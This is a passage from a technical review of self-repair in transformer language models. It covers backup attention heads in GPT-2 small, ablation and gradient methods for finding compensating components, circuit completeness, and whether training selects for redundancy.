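One would also expect a nearly straight response when researchers change one or two neurons by a modest amount, because any smooth function looks almost straight over a short enough range. The more informative result is that most gains are negative rather than zero. This is hard to reconcile with a switch that fires as soon as the core departs from its normal value, because such a switch would jump between +1 and +½ and then stay flat.

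Switches whose thresholds vary from pair to pair are harder to exclude, because the held-out measurements are averages over hundreds of pairs. If a component switched on at a dose of 0.8 for one pair and 0.1 for another, the average could rise smoothly even though each response was abrupt. Plotting each pair's response separately would show whether this happens.

### Which backup heads follow the law

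Most of the evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at one position. Ahmad and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, whose components other researchers had already identified. They paired each sentence with a copy that swapped the two names, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, and seven of them passed the test.

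| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Gain | Follows the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | negative | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
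| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

All seven are counterweights. Five of the seven heads labelled as backups pass, but Wang and colleagues did not include head 11.6 in their original list. Four of the six original backup heads in layers 10 and 11 pass.

Head 11.10 fails because its response is curved. It responds to the core largely through head 10.7. Holding head 10.7 at its reversed value along with the core made head 11.10's response nearly straight and almost quadrupled its gain. This fits McDougall and colleagues' earlier finding that head 11.10 suppresses a word more when head 10.7 suppresses it less.

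The weights suggest the same mechanism McDougall and colleagues described, in which the name movers change what later heads attend to. Heads had larger gains when their query weights better matched what the name movers write (rank correlation 0.82). The key and value weights showed no such relationship.

The count of seven depends on how the researchers replaced each later head's output. Here they used the head's output on the partner sentence in the intact model. In the true-or-false experiments, they had taken the replacement from a run with the core dosed. With replacements from a dosed run, all ten heads pass, although the lines predict the held-out doses less closely.

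The test for straightness is also easy to pass, since it only requires that the curved term in a head's response be no larger than the linear one. A curved term half as large as the linear one can make the response completely flat at dose +1, which is how a backup that does not respond to small disturbances would behave. The heads that passed had curved terms at most 0.57 times as large as their linear ones, so this affects few of them, if any.

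Head 10.6 is the hardest to reconcile with the law. Its direct contribution tripled in the ablation experiment by Gong and colleagues, but its gain in the dose experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. The backup heads also matter less overall in the dose experiment than in the ablation experiments. Head 10.7's gain is nearly three times the combined gain of the five passing backup heads.

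The dose scale may explain the difference. Changing the dose alters only the part of the name movers' output that distinguishes one name from the other, whereas zero ablation removes the whole output. Most backup heads respond mainly to something in that output other than the name's logit. If some of it is the same whichever name the name movers copy, changing the dose would not affect it, and a backup head could respond strongly to an ablation but hardly at all to a change in dose. The experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Gong and colleagues also removed head 10.0.

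### Released or recruited

Gong and colleagues say that ablating the name movers "recruits" dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ablation passively releases opposition that was already there, although their appendices also call the response "recruitment". Whether these descriptions conflict depends on what "dormant" means.

A component can be both dormant and a counterweight if "dormant" means that it contributes nothing in the intact model. The component with an own term of 2 and a gain of −2 contributes nothing at dose +1, but any weakening of the core makes it contribute more. The two descriptions conflict only if "dormant" means that the component doesn't respond to the core until the core fails, so that its gain is zero near the intact state.

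Gong and colleagues proved that measuring components one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They constructed a case in which the two have the same activation, ablating either one alone has the same effect on the output, and small changes to either affect the output equally. Only removing the primary components shows which one is the backup. The proof does not show that the backup heads of GPT-2 small are such a case, and those heads are not fully dormant, since they supply about a fifth of the logit difference in the intact model.

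Backup heads are still hard to identify before anything is removed. Gong and colleagues tested several scores for distinguishing the eight backup heads from the other heads. The best score based only on the intact model ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring how much more each head mattered after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

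This proof is consistent with the finding that weights partly predict the gains, because it concerns measurements of each component on its own. The match between weights concerns a pair of components, since it compares what one writes with what the other reads. A gain also concerns a pair, since it describes how one component's effect depends on the state of another. Gong and colleagues measured this dependence by ablating the name movers.

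On the name task, "released" fits the existing evidence better for most backup heads. Their combined response grew steadily as Gong and colleagues turned down the name movers, with no visible threshold. But this was again an average, which can hide a few heads that behave differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not rule out a component that has almost no gain in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

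### How much of the repair is released suppression

The closest thing to an independent check is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, November 2026), a study of model compression that does not cite the dose experiments. It measured self-repair on the name task in larger models. The study zero-ablated the heads that copy the right name and divided the repair into three parts: weaker suppression by heads like 10.7, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the final normalization.

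In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest copying heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalization. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression. The suppressing heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so reducing their suppression further could restore little more.

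Most of the repair in GPT-2 XL therefore did not come from known suppressing heads reducing their suppression. Ahmad and colleagues' account could still hold, because a component can have a negative gain while supporting the right answer in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues would count such a component's response among the other components. They did not measure gains, so their figures cannot show how many of those components were counterweights.

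They also removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models and found that self-repair on this task is weaker in larger models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up about 0.55 logits, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it made up only about 0.12.

Part of the difference comes from how much suppression an ablation could release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its final value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they lowered it by only 0.2, or about 5%. We would expect this if ablation releases suppression that was already present, at least for these heads.

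The backup heads in the larger, 12-billion-parameter model still responded. After an ablation that removed about 0.85 logits, the net direct response of the remaining heads was only 0.07, but when Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest, but did not test, that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel in the net sum.

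Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues complicates the idea that the copying heads directly hold back the backup heads. It removed the copying heads' output only from the input to selected backup heads, leaving it available to every other component. If the backup heads were responding directly to that output, they should have contributed more, as they did after a full ablation. Their average contribution instead barely changed or fell slightly, so much of their response to a full ablation must depend on changes in other components. Measuring the gain by dosing the core would include these indirect routes, but comparing the core's weights with a backup head's weights would miss them.

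## What ablation can show when other components compensate

Researchers ablate a component to find out whether it matters, but self-repair can make the result misleading. The component looks unimportant if later components make up for its loss. Those later components also look unimportant when researchers ablate them on their own, because in the intact model there is no loss to make up for.

Both errors occur in the Mary and John task. Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, then the eight backup heads, and then all eleven heads together:

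| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.57 | 0 |
| Name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Backup heads | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.27 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone reduces the model's logit difference by little more than a tenth, while ablating both reduces it by half. Someone who tested each group separately would expect a combined drop of 0.58 and would underestimate both groups.

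*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces the problem to what an ablation tests, which is whether the output would have been different without the component. If something else would have produced the same output, the ablation shows no difference. The paper argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, as one would expect given that engineers can often delete much of a trained network with little loss.

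### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues used a simple example to explain why redundancy makes a circuit hard to check. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel, and it answers correctly if either one works. This arrangement is an OR gate. A researcher who has found only C1 can ablate everything else and still get the right answer, so C1 passes the usual test of a circuit, called faithfulness:

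faithfulness gap = |performance of the model − performance of the circuit|

C1 has a gap of zero, yet it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness. It ablates the same set of heads, K, from both the model and the circuit and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |performance of the model without K − performance of the circuit without K|

Choosing K = C1 exposes the omission. The model still answers correctly through C2, but the circuit has no components left and fails. If a right answer scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the incompleteness is 1, the largest possible value.

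The worse of two explanations can score better on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive version that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The naive circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap, 0.1 against 0.46 for the full circuit. But when they ablated whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, the naive circuit lost far more of its performance than the model did.

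A complete circuit must match the model for every subset K of its heads, and the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then searched for bad cases by building K one head at a time, each time drawing ten heads at random and adding the one that most widened the gap between circuit and model. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

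The search looks for the worst case, so 87% is not an estimate for a typical knockout, but it shows that the circuit predicts the effect of some ablations very badly. The sets were also hard to interpret. One combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from such mixtures what the circuit was missing.

### A backup that single ablations cannot find

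The greedy search detects that something is missing without identifying it. Gong and colleagues wanted to find the missing heads. Their proof that single measurements in the intact model can miss a dormant backup uses a model in which a primary component and a backup can both supply the same part of a logit. With a contribution of 2, it is

contribution = 2 × [p + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is 1 when the primary works and 0 when it is ablated, and b is defined the same way for the backup. A third component is also active but does not affect the output.

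| Ablated | Contribution to the logit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 |
| Primary | 2 |
| Backup | 2 |
| Irrelevant component | 2 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 2 |

No single ablation changes the output, so all three components look equally unimportant. Gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, can't distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component either, because the formula multiplies b by zero while p is 1. The two can be told apart only once the primary is removed, when ablating the backup changes the output and ablating the irrelevant component does not.

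Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures this difference for every head:

growth = (effect of ablating the head when the primaries are already ablated) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

In the table, the backup's growth is 2 and the irrelevant component's is 0. Growth subtracts the importance a head already had, so it is 0 for a head that matters equally in both conditions.

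The method measures the size of an effect by the change in every token's logit. It gives more weight to tokens that were more likely under the intact model and ignores any shift that all tokens share. Researchers can therefore use it without knowing the right answer, but they need a list of the primary heads. With three name movers and 141 other heads, the method takes 283 ablation runs.

One could instead test each of the 141 heads with one name mover removed at a time. This takes 567 runs and misses any effect that appears only when two or three name movers are removed. Removing all three at once captures every such interaction but does not show which combination was responsible.

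### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking of the 141 heads by how often it places a known backup above a head that isn't one. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard measure of a head's importance in the intact model scored 0.665. Random ranking would score 0.5.

The comparison between the two conditions accounts for most of this advantage. Gong and colleagues also tried two faster methods that estimate the effect of an ablation from gradients, and these improved in the same way:

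| How the effect is estimated | Intact model only | Name movers ablated only | Difference between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Gradients (attribution patching) | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Gradients with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Two other measurements of the intact model did much better than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks the name movers' activity scored 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name scored 0.96. These results are consistent with the proof, which concerns measurements of each component by itself and assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but the real backup heads already behave somewhat like name movers. The attention ranking relies on knowing what a name mover does, and researchers would not have the equivalent knowledge for an unfamiliar circuit.

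The score of 0.941 also overstates how cleanly the ranking separates the known backup heads from the rest. Only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, so a method can rank most of them fairly high and still put many other heads above them. The top twenty contained only six of the eight.

The labels may also favour conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their influence after a knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test on their second list of five heads, which they had compiled without ablating the name movers. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

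### Removing the wrong heads

Any large disturbance might make the backup heads more important. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were at similar depths to the name movers and whose removal hurt performance and shifted the output by similar amounts. They used each of the 16 closest matches in place of the name movers. The average score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

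Sets of heads with a known role in the circuit did not work well either. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave a score of 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359. Partly correct sets did better. One name mover alone scored 0.94, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

These controls show that the damage to the output does not determine which heads grow in importance. But the wrong sets were matched to the name movers' net damage, which is only 0.28 because other heads compensate. The name movers' direct contribution is 2.52, about nine times as large, so ablating the wrong sets probably removed much less signal for later heads to respond to. Matching on direct contribution would be a harder test, though GPT-2 small may not have three other heads that contribute so much.

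### Completing the circuit

If the method finds missing backups, adding its top heads to an incomplete circuit should make the circuit respond more like the full model when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The circuit with the originally documented backups scored 0.30.

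The test covers only one choice of K, the name movers, so it doesn't show whether the additions would also close the gaps of up to 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found by greedy search. A simpler method, ranking heads by their importance after the name movers are removed, reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, but was much worse at finding the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the model's response without containing the right heads.

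In another test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with the eight selected heads and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, but the two logit differences were 0.99 apart on the average prompt, compared with 1.24 when they used random heads instead of the selected eight.

The method also worked less well outside this circuit. GPT-2 small's name circuit is the only one with a documented list of backups, so the researchers needed another way to measure which heads do the repair. They ablated a set of primary heads, fixed one other head's output to its value from the intact run, and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for four kinds of primary head, using three prompt templates for each kind.

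Growth agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The mean rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

Gong and colleagues then tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated text, and conditional co-ablation did not keep the large advantage it had on the name task. In each model, they ablated four induction heads along with the ten heads that each method ranked highest. Averaged over model families, the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as random ones, while those chosen by gradients with GradDrop, using only the intact model, did 6.86 times as much.

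Conditional co-ablation also addresses only one of the two errors. It finds hidden backups once the primary components are known. Self-repair can hide the primary components too, and Gong and colleagues leave finding them as a separate problem.

### Holding other components still

Measuring a component's direct effect can reveal a contribution that compensation hides, because the direct effect excludes any response from the rest of the network. The name mover heads contribute 2.52 by this measure, compared with 0.28 when that response is included.

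But the direct effect misses heads that affect the output only through other heads, and it overrates components whose contributions are cancelled by later components in every ordinary run. Ahmad and colleagues add that the measure is less reliable for components further from the output, and they say this is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the circuit, can also measure a head's influence on later heads. It holds the other attention heads at their original outputs, so they cannot compensate, but it recomputes the MLP layers along the way, so neurons can still offset part of the change. It also does not reveal the backup heads unless researchers ablate the name movers first.

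Researchers can also freeze normalization alone. This removes rescaling, but heads and neurons can still respond to the ablation. The share of self-repair due to rescaling depends on how one measures it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, freezing normalization raised the score for finding backups from 0.941 to 0.983, because heads other than the backups no longer seemed to grow in importance.

Freezing only a few suspected backups after ablating the primary heads can show that the backups' response matters, but a larger drop in the logit difference does not mean that the frozen heads are better backups. Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads chosen by GradDrop, none of which was a known backup, and the logit difference fell by 1.36. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57.

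### Correcting the gradients

Ablating every component of a large model often takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters, where testing each neuron at each position separately would require 2.7 billion ablations. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these ablations from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change an ablation would make to a component's output by the gradient, which measures how strongly the final result responds to small changes in that output.

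The estimate can be badly wrong when self-repair is strong. Suppose a component directly adds 1.0 to a logit but also causes a later layer to reduce that logit by 0.9. Its true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. In a twelve-layer model, blocking the layer that compensates gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. These values sum to 1.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 because the run that blocks the component's own layer contributes nothing, so the estimate becomes 0.1.

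In this example GradDrop recovers the true total effect, but the component's direct effect is ten times as large. GradDrop mainly corrects errors in predicting an ablation's result, and here that result is itself misleading. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their target gives little weight to components whose loss other components make up for, and they expect GradDrop to help only somewhat. They also question whether finding components with large direct effects needs a new method, since calculating every component's direct effect already takes little compute.

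*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* deals with compensation inside a single attention head. Removing one token from consideration raises the head's attention to the others. Suppose two tokens carry the same useful information and together receive 99.1% of the attention. If one is removed, the other's share rises to about 98.2%, and the head's output hardly changes. The head loses the information only when both are removed.

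The paper reports this pattern in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. Its adjusted gradient approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. Circuits found this way were more faithful than those from other methods on one measure, but about as good as those from an existing gradient method on another. The adjustment applies within a head, so it would not reveal a separate backup head that is inactive in the intact model.

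### Breaking a good run and restoring a bad one

All of these methods start from a run that works and damage it, which researchers call noising. They can also start from a run on altered text, where the model lacks the information it needs, and restore one component's output from the original run. This is denoising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways for two inputs to combine, and the two procedures detect different ones:

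| How the inputs combine | Damage one input in a good run | Restore one input in a bad run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND: both are needed | output lost | no change |
| OR: either is enough | no change | output restored |
| ADDER: each supplies a part | part lost | part restored |

Using both procedures therefore reveals the redundant OR paths that noising alone would miss. In the name circuit, the paper found that OR gates usually join components in nearby layers. The name movers and backup heads fit this pattern, since they are all in layers 9 to 11.

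Real heads are seldom exact logic gates. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two procedures disagree for each head in GPT-2 small:

effect of damaging the head in a good run = effect of restoring it in a bad run + interaction

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Restoring the output of name mover 9.9 in a bad run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Damaging it in a good run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. One likely reason the two effects differ is that the altered sentence contains three unrelated names. "Mary" is not among them, so later heads cannot attend to "Mary" and suppress it.

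Denoising thus reveals a name mover that self-repair had hidden, but it misses other heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank among the 26 most important heads by noising, but only one of them does by denoising. These heads form a chain that detects a repeated name, so restoring one has little effect without the others.

Denoising can also miss a backup, because it restores the head's output from the intact run, when the name movers were suppressing it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had to ablate the name movers to see which heads' effects then increased. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect as before, so resembling a name mover is poor evidence that a head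 replaces one.

Interactions between heads can be large enough to reverse a group's apparent role. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

Researchers can shrink the interactions by using altered text that is closer to the original. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. But the swapped sentences still contained a repeated name, and the induction heads no longer ranked among the top 26. They recommend reporting the interaction as a warning sign instead of trying to remove it. They think only a search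 through combinations of components is guaranteed to account for it, and that is impractical in large models.

### When a joint effect exceeds the sum

Ablating the name movers and backup heads together did about twice as much damage as the sum of the single-head effects. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* gives a reason to be cautious about treating any such excess as evidence of redundancy, although its evidence comes from vision models.

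The study compared the damage from ablating groups of blocks with the damage from its size-matched controls. It made each control by shuffling the entries of the change that an ablation would cause. Using the same shuffle for two blocks' changes also preserved how closely those changes aligned.

Two disturbances in similar directions can compound even if the components do not back each other up. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of removing each block alone. Controls with matching alignment did at most 2.5 times the sum, so these groups carried shared information. For the four pairs with the strongest interaction, the ratio was 1.4 to 2.3, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the controls, and removing the pair did significantly more damage than its control in only one case.

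Gong and colleagues found that the effects of randomly chosen heads roughly add up, but random heads probably differ from the name-copying heads in the size and alignment of their outputs. A shuffled control would show how much of the excess comes from these differences, but not which heads compensate for which.

### Whether partial repair hides much

Self-repair is usually partial, so important components might still stand out under ablation. If later components always restored 70% of a loss, every measured effect would shrink to 30% of its size and the ranking would stay the same. Name mover 9.9 gives some support to this argument. It falls from first place to twelfth when Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank heads by noising, but remains well inside the top 26.

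Ablation reliably ranks components by their contribution only if the network repairs a similar share of each one's effect. Rushing and Nanda found that this share varies widely, even between heads in the same layer. Suppose one head contributes 1.0 and the network restores 70% of it, while another contributes 0.4 and the network restores nothing. Ablation gives 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second, which reverses their order. Ahmad and colleagues showed that the amount of signal an ablation removes also varies from prompt to prompt, which makes small differences in rank harder to trust.

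Partial repair helps even less in finding the backup heads. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads by noising would miss some of them.

How much these errors matter depends on what the ablation is for. A rough list of the most important components may still be fairly accurate despite self-repair. The errors are more serious for someone who wants to confirm that they have removed a behaviour because, as Gong and colleagues point out, other components may still be able to produce it.

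### Which component is responsible

If either of two components could have produced an output, it is unclear which one caused it. Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In overdetermination, several causes are at work and each would have been enough to produce the effect. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effect they contribute to. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and another would have done so if the first had failed.

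*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* classifies both backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. That label fits the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof, but real backup heads are a mixed case because they are already active in the intact model.

In both situations, we get the wrong answer if we ask whether the output would have changed without the component. Theories of actual causality, which concern the causes of particular events, use a more careful test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, something is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we fix certain other parts of the system. Further conditions prevent an idle backup from counting as a cause just because it would have acted in other circumstances.

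In the model with the dormant backup, the backup contributes nothing to the intact run. If we hold its contribution at zero and ablate the primary, the output falls from 2 to 0, so the primary caused the output. This is the same procedure as freezing the backup heads at their intact outputs while ablating the name movers. The definition gives a reason to do this when we want to explain how the model reached its answer on a particular run.

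With C1 and C2, both circuits are causes, but each shares the credit. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in *Responsibility and blame*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive)

Halpern illustrates the idea with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Only C2 would have to fail for C1 to become decisive, and the same is true in reverse, so each circuit has a responsibility of 1/2.

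To apply this to GPT-2 small, we have to choose an outcome. If the outcome is that the model prefers "Mary" to "John", even the two groups together are often not decisive. After Gong and colleagues ablated all eleven heads, the model still preferred the right name in 71% of sentences, so other components were enough in those cases.

If the outcome is the size of the logit difference, we can divide the 1.30 drop from removing both groups between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by averaging each group's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 if they go first and by 1.00 if the backups are already gone, an average of 0.64. Removing the backups lowers it by 0.30 if they go first and by 1.02 if the name movers are already gone, an average of 0.66. By this measure, the two groups are almost equally responsible.

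The Shapley values measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" depends on having each group available, while the direct contributions, which are much larger for the name movers, describe how the model produced "Mary" on an ordinary run.

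## Whether training selected for compensation

Calling head 10.6 of GPT-2 small a backup suggests that it exists because other heads sometimes fail, just as a hospital keeps a backup generator because its mains supply sometimes fails. But nobody ablated the model's heads while OpenAI was training it. Whether the label fits depends on what it means for a head to exist for that reason, and on whether anything in training could have made that true.

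### Two senses of "function"

Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to circulating blood, regardless of how hearts came about. Head 10.6 is a backup in this causal-role sense because it contributes more to the choice of "Mary" when the name movers are removed.

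A part can easily have a causal-role function, because these functions depend on which capacity a researcher wants to explain and can arise by accident. For example, the final normalization has the causal role of restoring part of a lost logit, although it would perform the same division in a model that nobody ablated.

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) proposed a stricter sense, in which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) tied that explanation to natural selection. On this view, pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, because selection favoured pumping in its ancestors.

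Attention heads have no ancestors, but Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) also counts differential retention as selection, as when some synapses survive because of what they do and others disappear. Training only partly fits this theory, which requires a population in which some items fare better than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead repeatedly adjusts all the weights of one network in the direction that lowers the loss. A natural adaptation is to call a part's effect selected if it lowered the loss during training and thereby guided the adjustments that built or preserved that part.

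The claim that one head is there to back up another requires the selected-effect sense, because it is about why the head exists. Measurements on the finished model cannot establish this claim. If GPT-2 small's exact weights had arisen by accident, every ablation would give the same result, but no head would be there to back up another.

### Why training should not keep an idle backup

The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof makes the difficulty concrete. The primary component (p) and the backup (b) together contribute 2 × [p + (1 − p) × b] to a logit. Suppose that training can adjust b smoothly. Each small increase in b then raises the logit at the rate

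2 × (1 − p)

While the primary works, p is 1 and the rate is zero. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it would neither create nor preserve the backup. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would slowly erode a component that only serves as a backup.

The rate is above zero whenever p is below 1. If something disables the primary on one training run in ten, the average rate is 0.2, and training favours the backup because it compensates for failures. Alternatively, the primary might never fail but do only four fifths of the job on a typical text. The rate is then 0.4, and training favours the second component because it handles ordinary variation in its input. An ablation would be an extreme case of that variation.

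Training might also have kept the second component because it helps with some other task, which would make its compensation here a by-product. Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that they think gradient descent is unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules, but that components that do different things overall can look redundant when researchers study a single task. Their test on repeated random tokens showed that the backup heads of GPT-2 small do copy tokens in other settings.

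McGrath and colleagues find the hydra effect puzzling from an engineering perspective because it seems to waste parameters on protecting a model against a kind of damage that will never occur in use.

### Dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arose from dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives GPT-2's dropout rate as 10%. The usual form for transformers zeroes individual attention weights and individual numbers in a layer's output, so it almost never removes a whole head. It can still stop a name mover from copying a name for one prediction, by zeroing the head's attention to that name. If GPT-2's training used this form, each name mover lost its attention to a given name on a tenth of training passes, and all three lost it together on about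 one pass in a thousand.

Any compensation that training favoured for this reason would be a selected effect in the full sense. But dropout favours robustness, and a network can be robust without self-repair. If four heads each independently add 0.5 to a logit, removing one reduces their combined contribution by only a quarter, even though self-repair is zero because the other heads' outputs don't change.

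*Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes a version of dropout that removes entire attention heads during training. Translation models trained this way lost less quality when the researchers later pruned heads. They also relied less on the dominant head in each layer, so at least part of their robustness probably came from spreading computation more evenly across heads.

McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or random skipping of layers, and wrote that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. The Pythia models also show self-repair and were also trained without dropout. Self-repair in general therefore does not require dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Comparing these models with GPT-2 small cannot settle that, because they differ from it in many other ways.

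Liu and colleagues pretrained two sizes of Pythia, along with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, at dropout rates from zero to 30%. The models trained without dropout did better on nearly every measure. The BERT models trained without it were also easier to edit with one of the two methods tested for changing stored facts. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, all of which an edit has to change.

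Multiple copies would be roughly the kind of redundancy Wang and colleagues had in mind. But the evidence for such copies is indirect, since the second editing method showed no significant difference and Liu and colleagues did not measure self-repair. They released their pretrained models, so someone could run Rushing and Nanda's ablations on them to see whether self-repair rises with the dropout rate.

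### Components that fail during training

McGrath and colleagues proposed an alternative to the dropout hypothesis, though they stress that their alternative is conjecture. They drew on the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who separated the question of what a behaviour is good for from how it develops, among other questions. The hydra effect might be useless to a finished model but still have helped during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, the result is a kind of "natural dropout", and a layer that can take over limits the damage.

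Compensation would be a selected effect only if heads failed often enough during training. Gradient descent responds to the current loss and cannot prepare for future failures. When an update damages a head, later updates strengthen whatever can replace it. Once the damaged head recovers, the replacement is idle again and training no longer maintains it. For training to maintain backups, failures would therefore have to recur before the idle components fade. A replacement that survived after a single failure would be a leftover from that failure.

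Some evidence suggests that functions move between heads during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the heads that carry grammatical agreement in Pythia models. In ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the three most important heads changed in every run, and the single most important head changed in six. In at least one run, the model had setbacks late in training and had to relearn agreement. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reached a compatible result, which Dahiya and Blondin summarise as stable roles filled by changing heads.

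However, a gradual handover is different from a breakdown, and these findings do not show that another head was compensating when one lost its role. To test natural dropout, researchers could look for moments when an important head deteriorates and check whether self-repair of that head increases afterwards. They would need frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a brief failure could start and end between two of them. Researchers could also deliberately damage heads at different rates to find how often failures must occur for backups to persist.

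McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They do not explain how superposition would lead one layer to take over from another.

### Work that an earlier head left undone

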